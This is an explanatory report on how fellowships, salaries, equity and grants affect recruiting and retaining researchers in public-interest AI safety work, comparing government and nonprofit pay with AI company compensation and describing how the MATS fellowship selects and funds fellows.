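# Fellowships, Salaries and Career Incentives for Public-Interest AI Safety Work

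## What is public-interest AI safety work, and what would it mean to retain people in it?

AI safety is technical and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The harm could come from people who misuse an AI system, for instance to plan a cyberattack, or from a system that acts against its developers' intentions. Some AI safety researchers work for AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which develop and sell advanced AI models. Others work for public-interest employers, meaning government bodies, universities and nonprofits whose AI safety work does not depend on selling AI systems. Both kinds of employer want much the same people, but the companies can pay far more. Governments and charitable funders have responded with fellowships, special pay, grants and university posts, which they hope will bring researchers into public-interest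 work and keep them there.

Whether such a scheme succeeds depends on whether success means keeping people in AI safety generally or in public-interest work specifically. A researcher who trains with a charity's funding and then joins Anthropic's safety team has stayed in AI safety but left public-interest work.

### The work and the employers

*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, uses the term AI safety for any work on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, technical or not. A large part of this work is testing, which testers usually call evaluation. They set a model tasks, such as finding a flaw in software, and record how far it gets and whether its safeguards hold. Alignment researchers study how to train a model to do what its developers intend, including in situations the training did not cover. Interpretability researchers try to work out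 from a model's internal calculations why it gives the answers it does. Policy analysts work on laws, technical standards and international agreements, and explain to officials what the test results mean.

Alignment is the best known of these activities, but Nguyen and Barnett (2026) point out in *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* that much of the AI safety community works instead on capability evaluations, risk assessments, policy, demonstrations, and "control", which means monitoring and restricting models that may not be trustworthy. The mix matters for retention because AI companies probably do not compete equally hard to hire people from each of these areas.

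Public-interest employers include the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models; METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group at the University of California, Berkeley. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of the research literature, draws its AI safety papers from a list of 35 labs that includes these three as well as Anthropic, Google Research and Meta. Scholars mapping a field's publications have little reason to separate the first three employers from the last three, but anyone studying retention in public-interest work has to. A few employers fit neither group, such as Goodfire, a start-up that builds interpretability tools and is not a nonprofit.

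### How many people do this work

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, so all figures are estimates. The most detailed recent one is McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which puts the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time staff count as one), with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. For each organisation he listed, McAleese looked at its team page, LinkedIn and publications, then made what he describes as an intuitive guess at its headcount. In 2022 he had estimated 400 people in total. 80,000 Hours, in *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI?*, also estimated about 400 in 2023, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000.

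McAleese's lists include about 110 people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, a tenth of his total. Most of the rest work for public-interest employers. The main government bodies he lists employ about 135 people: 75 at the UK AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Roughly 130 more work in university groups doing technical work. Nonprofits employ the largest share of the remainder, and commercial start-ups employ several dozen people.

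The company figures are the weakest part of this count. One reader told McAleese that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 members, not the 30 he listed, and another was surprised by how few people he counted at Anthropic. He replied that he had included only teams working full-time on safety or interpretability, and that he could be underestimating.

Another count of safety staff at the companies is much higher. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of Parmy Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, estimates that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI do safety-related work. The four companies declined to give Olson their numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It counted 119 people at Anthropic, about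 three times McAleese's figure of 40. Glass.ai included security staff, fellows on temporary contracts and people who report software flaws for a reward. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still said the estimates were too low, but again gave no figures of their own.

Replacing McAleese's count of 110 company staff with Glass.ai's 373 raises the companies' share of the field from a tenth to just over a quarter. The higher figure may overstate their share because it combines a generous count of company staff with a strict count of everyone else, but it understates their share if the companies' objections are sound. The evidence supports little more than a range of a tenth to a quarter.

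Headcounts based on online profiles can be badly wrong. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) used LinkedIn CVs to estimate how many machine-learning researchers work at IT consultancies, and tested the method on firms whose strengths were already known. For Anthropic, which had 2,000 employees, the median estimate was nine research staff. The paper calls this implausibly low and attributes it to assumptions suited to consultancies and to the use of keywords without a language model reading the individual CVs. The study was not counting safety staff, and Glass.ai used a different method, but an error of that size is a reason to treat any headcount from public profiles as rough.

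The total of 1,100 is probably too low as well. At McAleese's growth rates of about 21% a year for technical work and 30% for the rest, it would reach nearly 1,400 by the autumn of 2026. 80,000 Hours, quoted in Sulzhenko's *What do I mean by AI Safety?*, says "a few thousand people" work on the most important risks. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is confident from knowing the organisations that thousands of people, rather than tens of thousands, work on misalignment alone. Neither figure comes with a list that readers could check, and Todd says the group has commissioned newer estimates but not published them.

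80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from BlueDot Impact, a small training nonprofit, now hold full-time AI safety jobs. If the whole field had only the 1,100 people McAleese found, almost all of them would be BlueDot alumni, which is hard to believe. Either the field is larger, or many BlueDot alumni hold jobs he would not count. The safest reading is that 1,100 is a floor for 2025 and the true figure for late 2026 is in the low thousands.

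### Where money acts on a career

An AI safety career often starts with a course, a student group or a podcast. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, a November 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez (2026) told listeners who had been waiting for the right moment to switch to AI safety that it had come. Salaries have little influence at this stage, while grants have more because they pay for the courses and the organisers. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, asked several hundred people in the field how they had chosen their path, and more than 60% named a specific recruiting or training project among the most important influences. 80,000 Hours, which reports that figure, is itself such a project, and the survey leaves out everyone who took a course and went elsewhere.

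Fellowships are the usual way to train people for this work. A fellowship is a fixed-term, paid place for training, research or policy work, usually with a mentor and with no promise of a job. Fellows receive a stipend, a living allowance rather than a salary. The stipend matters most to people who could not otherwise afford several months away from paid work. A policy fellowship places people in government or legislative offices, or pays them to develop policy proposals. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, lists programmes of both kinds that are open to outsiders and either paid or free. She notes that most explicitly accept applicants without a doctorate or earlier publications in machine learning.

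A fellow then needs a first job, and places are scarce. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train newcomers, expect about 2,000 research fellows and 300 others to pass through AI safety programmes in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. That is more people in one year than McAleese found in the entire field in 2025. Even if some fellows attend two programmes, many will finish with no public-interest post to go to. At this point, salary can determine which offer a strong candidate accepts, while a grant can create a post by paying a nonprofit to hire or an individual to work independently. A funder may also attach a service obligation, which requires the recipient to work in public service for a set time or repay the funding.

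An early-career stipend no longer helps to retain someone who is ready for a senior post. 80,000 Hours describes a field with many early-career people and few seasoned managers, where organisations struggle to fill senior positions. Salary matters a lot at this stage, and so does the pay gap, which is the difference in total pay, including company shares, between an AI company and a public-interest employer for comparable work. A research grant can let a professor keep a laboratory together. Governments can also settle for a tour of duty, in which someone joins for a few years and expects to leave again. Companies can use the same tools. Larkin's additions for November 2026 include the Anthropic Residency, which takes on senior technical people for paid research lasting between six weeks and six months.

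### Two meanings of retention

Field retention is the share of people still doing AI safety work after a stated time, whoever employs them. Public-interest retention is the share still working for a public-interest employer after that time. If everyone moved to safety jobs outside public-interest organisations, field retention would be 100% and public-interest retention would be zero. The table follows a hypothetical cohort of 100 fellows, and all its numbers are invented.

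| Invented cohort of 100 fellows | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety work at a public-interest employer | 55 | 25 |
| AI safety work at an AI company | 35 | 60 |
| Other work, outside public-interest employers | 10 | 15 |
| **Field retention** | **90%** | **85%** |
| **Public-interest retention** | **55%** | **25%** |

A programme that reported only field retention would show a small dip from 90% to 85%. Over the same two years the public-interest employers would have lost more than half of the fellows they had. A funder who wants more people working on AI safety anywhere could be content with this cohort. A government trying to staff a testing institute could not. (Whether safety work inside a company also serves the public is a separate dispute.)

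The stated time matters as much as the employer. Measured at one year, the invented programme looks like a reasonable supplier of public-interest staff.

### Why some people stay for less

Economists use the term "compensating differential" for the pay a worker gives up for a job's attractions or receives for its drawbacks. A researcher might accept a lower salary to work for a government because she can publish freely, believes in the mission or wants to influence regulation. Another might demand a higher one because hiring is slow or the job requires a security clearance.

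Suppose a researcher would take a government post that pays $50,000 a year less than a company's offer but would refuse one that pays $150,000 less. Her compensating differential, the largest pay cut she would accept for the government post, lies between those sums. The government can hire her by narrowing the pay gap to that amount, without matching the company's offer. The amount varies from person to person.

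This variation produces a selection effect, a difference between groups caused by who ends up in them rather than by anything done to them. The people still at a public institute after five years are disproportionately those who care least about money. Many of them will sincerely say that pay doesn't matter, but their answers are a poor guide to what would have kept the colleagues who left.

Selection also happens at admission. 80,000 Hours reports that one round of a fellowship at IAPS, a policy institute, drew thousands of applications. A programme with that many applicants can admit people who are already able and committed, and they will tend to do well afterwards whether or not the programme taught them anything.

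### What a retention rate leaves out

To credit a scheme with someone's career, evaluators need to know its counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what people did after the scheme and what they would have done without it. They cannot observe the latter, so they have to estimate it, for example by following applicants who narrowly missed a place.

Suppose the invented fellowship turned down another 100 people who were about as good as those it accepted. Three years later, 75 of them do AI safety work, including 30 for public-interest employers. The fellows' field retention was 85%, so the fellowship added ten people to the field, not 85. It also left public-interest employers with five fewer people than they would have had without it, perhaps because the training made fellows more attractive to companies.

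BlueDot shows how far the two quantities can differ. Nearly 1,000 alumni of its courses have jobs in AI safety. 80,000 Hours supposes that the courses made each of them around 10% more likely to join the field, and so credits the courses with the equivalent of about 100 careers. The 10% is an illustrative assumption, not a measurement. With the same number of alumni, 2% would give about 20 careers and 50% would give about 500.

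In a field with more applicants than jobs, a fellow may take a post that another capable person would have filled, in which case the fellowship changes the fellow's life without enlarging the workforce. 80,000 Hours partly answers this concern by arguing that some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants but few have what the employer is looking for, and that the best candidate is often much better than the runner-up. On that view, a better hire is a real gain even when the number of jobs stays fixed. The argument is stronger for senior posts, which employers sometimes cannot fill at all, than for junior ones.

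A low retention rate can mislead too. One hypothetical programme admits 100 committed graduates, 80 of whom would have entered AI safety anyway, and keeps 85 of the 100 in the field. Another admits 100 mid-career engineers, five of whom would have entered anyway, and keeps 40. The graduates' programme has more than twice the retention rate, but it added five people to the field, while the engineers' programme added 35.

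## How much more do AI companies pay?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) generally pays its senior technical staff up to £145,000 a year. OpenAI's UK subsidiary spent about £2.3 million per employee in 2025, roughly 16 times as much. More than two-thirds of the difference is equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. Employees can't know what the equity will eventually be worth when they accept the job, but the salaries alone are still far apart.

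### Pay by employer

AISI offers £85,000 to £95,000 at Level 4. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a job-board copy of an AISI advertisement, lists Level 7 at £145,000, just over half of which is a special allowance for technical staff. AISI will consider paying a research director more. These salaries are high for public research. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), a charity and the UK's national institute for data science and AI, advertised research associate posts in August at £45,505 to £51,465. Its pay is a poor guide to pay at specialist AI safety nonprofits such as METR, which compete more directly with AI companies for staff.

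The firmest UK figures on company pay come from the accounts that companies must file. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's UK subsidiary had an average of 110 staff that year and spent £87.3 million on wages and £168 million on share awards, or about £794,000 in salary and £1.5 million in shares per person. The 110 include sales and marketing staff as well as researchers, and a few very large packages can raise the average in so small a group. City AM's *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's UK staff cost almost £560,000 each, based on accounts from before the company's most rapid growth.

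Press reports often put average stock pay across OpenAI at $1.5 million. The figure comes from a Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*. The Journal used financial data that OpenAI had shown to investors in the summer of 2025, when it had about 4,000 staff, so the full-year figure was partly a projection. OpenAI declined to comment. The UK accounts make the figure more plausible, since share awards there averaged about $2 million per employee.

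Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough estimates of pay across the profession in the United States, from about $50,000 a year for a postdoc (a researcher on a temporary contract after a doctorate) to over $30 million for the best-paid company researchers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that most researchers at the leading companies earn around $1 million, drawing on pay data from the website Levels.fyi for OpenAI researchers at two grades. It based its postdoc estimate on National Science Foundation data, and its estimate for tenure-track professors, who fall between the two extremes, on the 2024 Taulbee survey of computer scientists. The estimate for the best-paid researchers rests on news reports and is the least certain of the four.

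The highest offers are larger still. In 2025, Meta offered recruits for a new laboratory packages worth up to $300 million over four years, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

The table converts dollars at 75p, the approximate rate in late 2026.

| Post | Pay for one year | Equity included? | Basis and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoc, US | about $50,000 (£37,500) | None | Epoch AI estimate, May 2026 |
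| Research associate at a UK charity | £45,505–£51,465 | None | The Alan Turing Institute advertisement, August 2026 |
| Government researcher, AISI Level 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | None | AISI advertisement, undated |
| Government researcher, AISI Level 7 | £145,000 | None | IT Jobs Watch copy of advertisement, undated |
| Anthropic UK, average of all staff | almost £560,000 | Not stated | Company accounts in City AM, 2025 |
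| OpenAI UK, average of all staff | £794,000 | No | Company accounts in Ingham, for 2025 |
| OpenAI UK, average of all staff | £2.3 million | Yes | Company accounts in Ingham, for 2025 |
| Researcher at a leading AI company, US | about $1 million (£750,000) | Yes | Epoch AI estimate, May 2026 |
| Best-paid company researchers | over $30 million (£22.5 million) | Yes | Epoch AI estimate, May 2026 |
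| Largest Meta offers | up to $75 million (£56 million) | Yes | A quarter of the four-year total in *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, 2025 |

None of the company rows covers safety researchers alone. Safety researchers may earn less than colleagues who make the models more capable, or about the same if the company hires both from the same pool of candidates. The rows also mix countries and seniority levels, so the ratios between them are rough. But AISI's Level 7 salary is about a quarter of the average cost of an Anthropic employee in the UK, and less than a fifth of the average OpenAI salary there, excluding shares.

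Public pay compares much better with pay for ordinary technology jobs. Fore (2026), in *As AI threatens to replace tech jobs, startups are desperate*, cites an expected average starting salary of about $81,500 for American computer science graduates in 2026. AISI's Level 4 starts at the equivalent of $113,000. A government institute can therefore outbid many employers of programmers, but it struggles to compete with a small group of companies that want the same specialists.

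### Why a few researchers earn so much

To explain the pay gap, Epoch AI points to what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect, in which a small difference in ability produces a very large difference in pay. It doubts that most of the gap exists because the best researchers are many times better than the rest.

The effect occurs only when one person's work reaches a very large market and an employer cannot replace one excellent person with several good ones. Actors meet both conditions better than truck drivers do. An American actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers is 1.4.

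AI research meets the first condition because a handful of models serve almost a billion ChatGPT users, so a slight improvement to one model reaches all of its users. It meets the second because computing power is scarce. Epoch AI imagines a company that can run only ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets useful insights from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers does not help much because they tend to find the same two insights, so the company will pay a great deal for someone who can find the third.

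Competition between the companies pushes pay up further. If they believe that the winner of a race to automate human work will earn trillions of dollars, a researcher who even slightly improves their chance of winning is worth a huge salary. Senior researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that rivals have not run, and many manage teams. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* points out that salaries are small compared with the tens of billions of dollars the companies plan to spend on data centres.

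Epoch AI's argument is plausible but hard to test. Epoch AI concedes that it has no good way to measure a researcher's quality, so it cannot show how much of the pay gap comes from ability and how much from the superstar effect. It also acknowledges that the companies may misjudge what their researchers are worth. It adds in a note that superstars must be rare, since another one is worth less to a company that already has many. Fore estimates that fewer than 1,000 research scientists can build the most advanced language models.

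The superstar theory fits safety researchers less well. A researcher's method for making a model more reliable may reach the same billion users, but the company earns money from it only if customers will pay for reliability or the company could not release the model without it. Public-interest employers are even less able to pay high salaries on this basis. A test that reveals a dangerous flaw could benefit millions of people, but it brings a government institute no revenue from which to pay the person who designed it. If the superstar effect explains most of the pay gap, raising public salaries by a fifth or a half would not close it for the highest-paid researchers, though it could still matter a good deal to the larger number whom no company regards as superstars.

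The gap has also widened quickly. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites a New York Times estimate that DeepMind's staffing costs were about $345,000 per employee around the time Google bought it in 2014. By 2017, top pay in the field had reached about $500,000. Epoch AI expects superstar earnings to keep growing because more people will use AI and experienced researchers will direct large numbers of AI agents.

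### How equity makes leaving expensive

Companies mostly grant equity in one of two forms. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed "exercise price", so it gains value only if the share rises above that price. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share once they meet certain conditions. Both usually vest, meaning the employee earns them gradually by staying. Someone who resigns normally loses whatever has not yet vested.

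Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes a typical vesting schedule. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, received options when he joined in 2024. A quarter of them vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three. Under those terms, an employee who resigns after 11 months leaves with none of the options, and one who resigns after two years forfeits half. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains that most of Anthropic's restricted stock units also require four years' service, and that none could vest until the company had cleared the way for its stock market listing.

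Figures for Anthropic's stock options became public as the company prepared to list its shares. *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, puts option holders' paper gains at $119 billion as of 30 September 2026. About $73 billion of that had vested. Option holders would have given up the other $46 billion if they had all resigned that day.

How that wealth divides among individuals is much less certain. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that about 2,800 current and former Anthropic employees could each hold at least $1 million in vested equity. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that 598 employees other than the founders will each hold at least $100 million. Reuters could not verify either estimate. Hill's looks high, since 598 people would be almost two-thirds of Anthropic's workforce at the end of 2024. But even if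 Sacra's more modest estimate is right, many of these people have wealth that public salary scales were not designed to compete with.

Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so a cautious person should discount them. Companies have reduced that discount by arranging sales. In April 2026 Anthropic let selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sell shares at $25.91 each, and they sold about $4.66 billion worth, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Its November listing went further by giving every share a public price. Anthropic sold shares at $83, and the price closed the first day at just over $97, according to Stan (2026), *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Staff still cannot sell everything at once. Non-founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and can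 sell up to another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results.

A stock market listing discourages people with unvested shares from leaving, because they can see exactly what they would forfeit, but it makes a pay cut affordable for people whose shares have already vested. Someone who has just sold $2 million of stock may find £145,000 a year acceptable. Over the next few years, public-interest employers may therefore find it easier to recruit Anthropic's early staff than its recent hires.

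Rival companies can pay recruits for the unvested equity they would forfeit by changing jobs, which governments cannot do. Meta's offers in 2025 included such payments. OpenAI responded to the competition with retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. It also told staff that it would end a rule requiring them to work there for six months before any equity vested. That change reduces the financial risk of joining, because a recruit who leaves after a few months may still keep some equity.

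Turning down a job at an AI company can also be expensive. Anthropic options granted through 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents, so a researcher who turned down 10,000 of them for a university post passed up about $825,000 at the listing price. That figure overstates what the researcher knowingly gave up, because nobody knew in 2023 which AI companies would succeed, and most start-ups never produce such gains. It may still influence today's graduates, who have seen how much people gained by accepting these offers.

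### A government post and a company offer over four years

In May 2024 Anthropic advertised for an administrative business partner to manage leaders' calendars, arrange conferences and process expense claims. The Business Times reports that the job paid $140,000 to $190,000, with equity as "a major component" of total pay. Comparing this job with AISI's Level 7 is deliberately cautious, since Anthropic would presumably have offered a senior safety researcher more.

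Without equity, the government researcher earns slightly more. Four years at £145,000 come to £580,000, compared with $760,000 (£570,000) at the top of Anthropic's range and £420,000 at the bottom. AISI's employer pension contribution, 28.97% of base salary, would add about £80,000 to the government researcher's four-year total.

The advertisement did not give the size of the equity grant, so the table assumes either a very small grant of 10,000 options or a larger one of 100,000. Anthropic's options in 2024 had an average exercise price of $1.30. The gain on each option is the share price minus $1.30, or $24.61 at the April 2026 sale price and $81.70 at the listing price. When Anthropic granted the options, the shares behind the larger grant would have been worth $130,000, or $32,500 for each year of service.

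| Four-year total before tax | Share worth $25.91 | Share worth $83 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI Level 7, £145,000 a year | £580,000 | £580,000 |
| Anthropic, salary only | £570,000 | £570,000 |
| Anthropic, salary and 10,000 options | £755,000 | £1.18 million |
| Anthropic, salary and 100,000 options | £2.42 million | £6.70 million |

At the listing price, the administrator earns twice as much as the government researcher if she has only 10,000 options, and more than 11 times as much if she has 100,000. Almost all of the difference comes from the rise in the share price after she joined.

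The same figures can be used to estimate the cost of leaving. If she started in June 2024 with 100,000 options on Rao's vesting schedule, she would have served 29 of the 48 months by November 2026. If she resigned then, she would forfeit 19/48 of the grant, worth about £2.4 million at $83 a share. Earning that much before tax at AISI's Level 7 salary would take almost 17 years.

Her last options vest in 2028, and the share price could be far lower by then. A recruit who joins today can't expect a similar return, because the company is already worth more than $1 trillion and shares received at $83 would have to reach $166 just to double in value. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, told Reuters that people who started early in very junior roles should do better than those who arrived in very senior ones just before the listing. Sacra's head of research expects Anthropic to offer equity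 at hiring only to top recruits from now on. Those recruits may include senior safety researchers, but administrators will probably not get an offer like the one made in 2024.

For researchers, the gap in cash pay is likely to remain even if share prices fall. Four years at the average salary in OpenAI's UK accounts would pay about £3.2 million before any equity, more than five times the government total.

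### Computing power, models and colleagues

Some researchers would choose a company even at equal pay, partly for the computing power. Many questions in AI safety are about how a large model behaves during training, and answering them can mean training or altering such a model many times. A university group may have to use a much smaller model and hope that the result carries over. Companies own the hardware, but their safety teams have to compete for it, and Epoch AI describes the leading companies as short of computing power for their own experiments.

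Access to unreleased models is harder for a public-interest employer to buy. A company's staff can study a model during training and propose changes, while outsiders depend on what the company lets them see and when. A government institute may negotiate early access for testing, but that usually doesn't let it retrain the model or inspect every record of how the company built it. A researcher who needs that much access has few employers to choose from, whatever the public sector pays.

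Researchers are also drawn by colleagues, and often move in groups. Meta took more than 20 people from OpenAI in its 2025 recruiting drive, and Microsoft took more than 20 researchers and engineers from Google. Money clearly played a part in these moves, so it is unclear how much colleagues mattered. New researchers also learn by working with the people who built the leading models. Many of the results those people know are trade secrets, which university courses can't teach.

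Companies can also appeal to a sense of mission. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its listing, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. It must therefore balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in its case the responsible development of advanced AI. For applicants who find this convincing, a government job loses part of the moral advantage that might otherwise have made up for lower pay.

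## How do AI safety fellowships recruit people, and what do they pay?

MATS, the largest AI safety research fellowship, offered places to about 120 of roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026. It will pay fellows in its winter 2027 cohort $1,600 a week and provide housing. Anthropic's fellowship has been paying $3,850 a week, so newcomers face a pay gap even before their first job.

### One applicant's path through MATS

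MATS is a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London. It pairs each fellow with a mentor, an experienced researcher who supervises the fellow's project. Mentors may work for AI companies, nonprofits or government institutes. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and seven mentors for the first full-scale programme. Its *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that summer's cohort.

About one in 18 of the 2,203 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 received an offer, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS's application records on a separate website. Getting in was easier for winter 2023–24, when MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants.

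Suppose a software engineer with no research publications applied to MATS for summer 2026. She had until 18 January to fill in a general application, which MATS expected to take one or two hours. On it she chose one or more tracks, broad areas such as theory, policy or empirical research (experiments on AI models). A language model then checked whether she met a minimum standard. MATS forbids applicants from using language models unless a test allows it.

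A language model also scored the materials of everyone who passed this check. On the empirical track, research skill counted for 50% of the score, technical skill for 35% and soft skills for 15%, according to *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, part of the same analysis. MATS reduced the research mark if an applicant's experience was far from the projects they wanted to join. If the engineer earned 80 out of 100 on every part, her total would be 80 with directly relevant experience. If her experience counted as "distant", MATS would multiply her research mark by 0.6 and her total would fall to 64. Mentors who have only 12 weeks with a fellow have good reason to prefer someone who already knows the subject, but the formula works against people from other fields.

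MATS also assessed applicants' views by asking them to rank a list of AI risks and scoring how closely each ranking matched a reference ordering, as *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes. A high score could mean that an applicant understood the field's main arguments, or only that they agreed with whoever wrote the reference ordering. Either way, this screen favours people who are already committed to AI safety.

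The 1,059 people who reached the final stage applied to individual streams, each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors could set further tests and hold interviews before ranking their applicants, and applicants ranked the streams. Of the 108 people who accepted an offer, 40 got their first choice and 66 got one of their top three.

Applying takes a lot of time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) reports that its author spent 22 hours applying to MATS the previous winter, including 13 on questions for individual streams, and did not get in. If the 1,059 finalists of summer 2026 each spent that long, they spent about 23,000 hours in total, or more than 11 years of full-time work. The winter 2027 process was no less demanding. MATS asked for two essays of 200 to 600 words and a 20-minute reasoning test at the first stage, then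 gave those who advanced on the empirical track a three-to-five-hour coding assessment.

MATS defended its demanding process in its report on winter 2023–24. It expects most of its impact to come from a small number of exceptional fellows, and it would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one because mentors' time is scarce. Of the mentors it surveyed, 95% said that taking another fellow would slow their own projects. Many researchers still want to mentor, however. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, when MATS expected to admit 80. Money or MATS's own standards for mentors therefore limited the size of that cohort more than a shortage of volunteers did.

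#### How well the selection works

*MATS fellow selection* compares applicants' scores with the ratings that mentors later gave to those admitted. Across three cohorts, a standard coding test predicted admission fairly well. A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. Among admitted fellows, however, test scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings.

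The analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. That may go too far, because the comparison covers only people who had already been accepted. In winter 2023–24, 40% of accepted fellows got full marks, compared with 15% of applicants. The test can't predict who will do best among people with the same top score, but it may still have kept out people who could not program well enough.

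All the information in the applications together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. MATS probably turns away many people who would have done as well as some of those it admits. It has described applicants who narrowly missed a place as "generally quite talented".

#### The research, the reference and the extension

Our engineer started in June. She could expect at least an hour a week with her mentor. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps plan the work and clear obstacles. In a large group of streams called the megastream, researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and the nonprofit Redwood Research pitch projects in the first week, and fellows try some out before stating their preferences. Most fellows present their results at a symposium at the end of the program.

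By August she had some research to show and a mentor who could vouch for her. *C8 — Where do MATS alumni go?* summarises a survey in which 32 past fellows said MATS had helped them by improving their skills, 30 by strengthening their résumé, 24 by giving them professional connections and 21 by providing a mentor's reference. Answering was voluntary, and successful alumni were probably more likely to respond. The answers are still useful evidence of what fellows think they get from the programme, and three of the four benefits concern how a fellow looks to employers.

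A mentor's reference is useful because the mentor has watched the fellow choose a good research question and carry on when an experiment fails, and a résumé reveals little about either ability. References also help people get into fellowships. MATS favours applicants with referees at AI safety organisations, according to *MATS fellow selection*. This is awkward for the engineer, because the easiest way to get such a referee is to have already done a similar programme. It is hard to tell how much a reference helps a talented person, since none of the 17 talent programmes audited in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* publishes results for a comparison group.

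Twelve weeks is often too short to finish a paper. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, more than 60% of MATS fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety. Funding had become a bigger obstacle since the start, perhaps because their stipends were about to end. MATS offers an extension of six to 12 months to give fellows more time and funding. About three-quarters of fellows take it, according to the MATS call for summer 2026 applicants. The extension stipend is $7,680 a month for fellows starting in autumn 2026.

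At that rate, the engineer would receive $92,160 for a full year's extension, on top of $15,000 for the summer, and could put off looking for a job until autumn 2027. The extension would pay her about £69,000, so even a Level 4 salary at AISI, which starts at £85,000, would be a pay rise.

### What each programme offers

The eight programmes in the table last between nine weeks and five months. Pivotal's is the shortest, at nine weeks (*9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*). GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, gives its fellows three months for a supervised project (*Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up*, 2025). The terms for ERA, LASR Labs and Astra come from Larkin, and those for OpenAI's programme come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). Dashes mark missing figures.

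| Programme | Length | Stipend | Computing budget | Places | Host and funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS (winter 2027) | 12 weeks | $19,200, plus housing and meals | Up to $8,000 a month, or $16,000 on technical tracks | 120 in summer 2026 | MATS, in Berkeley and London, with outside funding |
| GovAI | 3 months | — | — | — | GovAI, in London and Washington |
| ERA | 10 weeks | Paid, plus meals and transport | Research expenses | — | ERA, in Cambridge, UK |
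| Pivotal | 9 weeks | — | — | — | Pivotal, in London |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | £15,000, plus food and travel support | — | — | London Initiative for Safe AI |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month | About $15,000 a month | — | Constellation, in Berkeley |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | $3,850, £2,310 or C$4,300 a week | About $15,000 a month | More than 200 since early 2025 | Anthropic, which also pays, in Berkeley and London |
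| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 5 months | Monthly | Computing support and credits for OpenAI's models | — | Constellation, in Berkeley, or remote, paid for by OpenAI |

MATS offers $6,400 a month in its call for winter 2027, though Larkin's map still lists its summer rate of $1,250 a week.

Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* reported the stipend and computing budget shown for Anthropic, and Anthropic gives the same figures in its advertisement for the May and July 2026 cohorts. For the January 2027 cohort, Anthropic lists the same computing budget but refers applicants to the job advertisement for the latest stipend.

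Anthropic's stipend is about twice Astra's and 2.4 times that of MATS, although MATS also provides free housing in Berkeley or London, which narrows the gap. An Anthropic fellow in London on £2,310 a week earns the equivalent of about £120,000 a year, well above AISI's Level 4 salary. A former Anthropic fellow who takes a junior post at a government institute may therefore earn less than they did during the fellowship.

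Nonprofits can also pay well when they have the money. According to Larkin, MATS also runs a residency of six to 24 months for researchers who already have their own agenda, which pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year. The top of that range is about £214,000, far more than the £145,000 AISI pays its senior technical staff. The residency takes at most 30 people a year, so most of the hundreds who finish a fellowship can't get a place.

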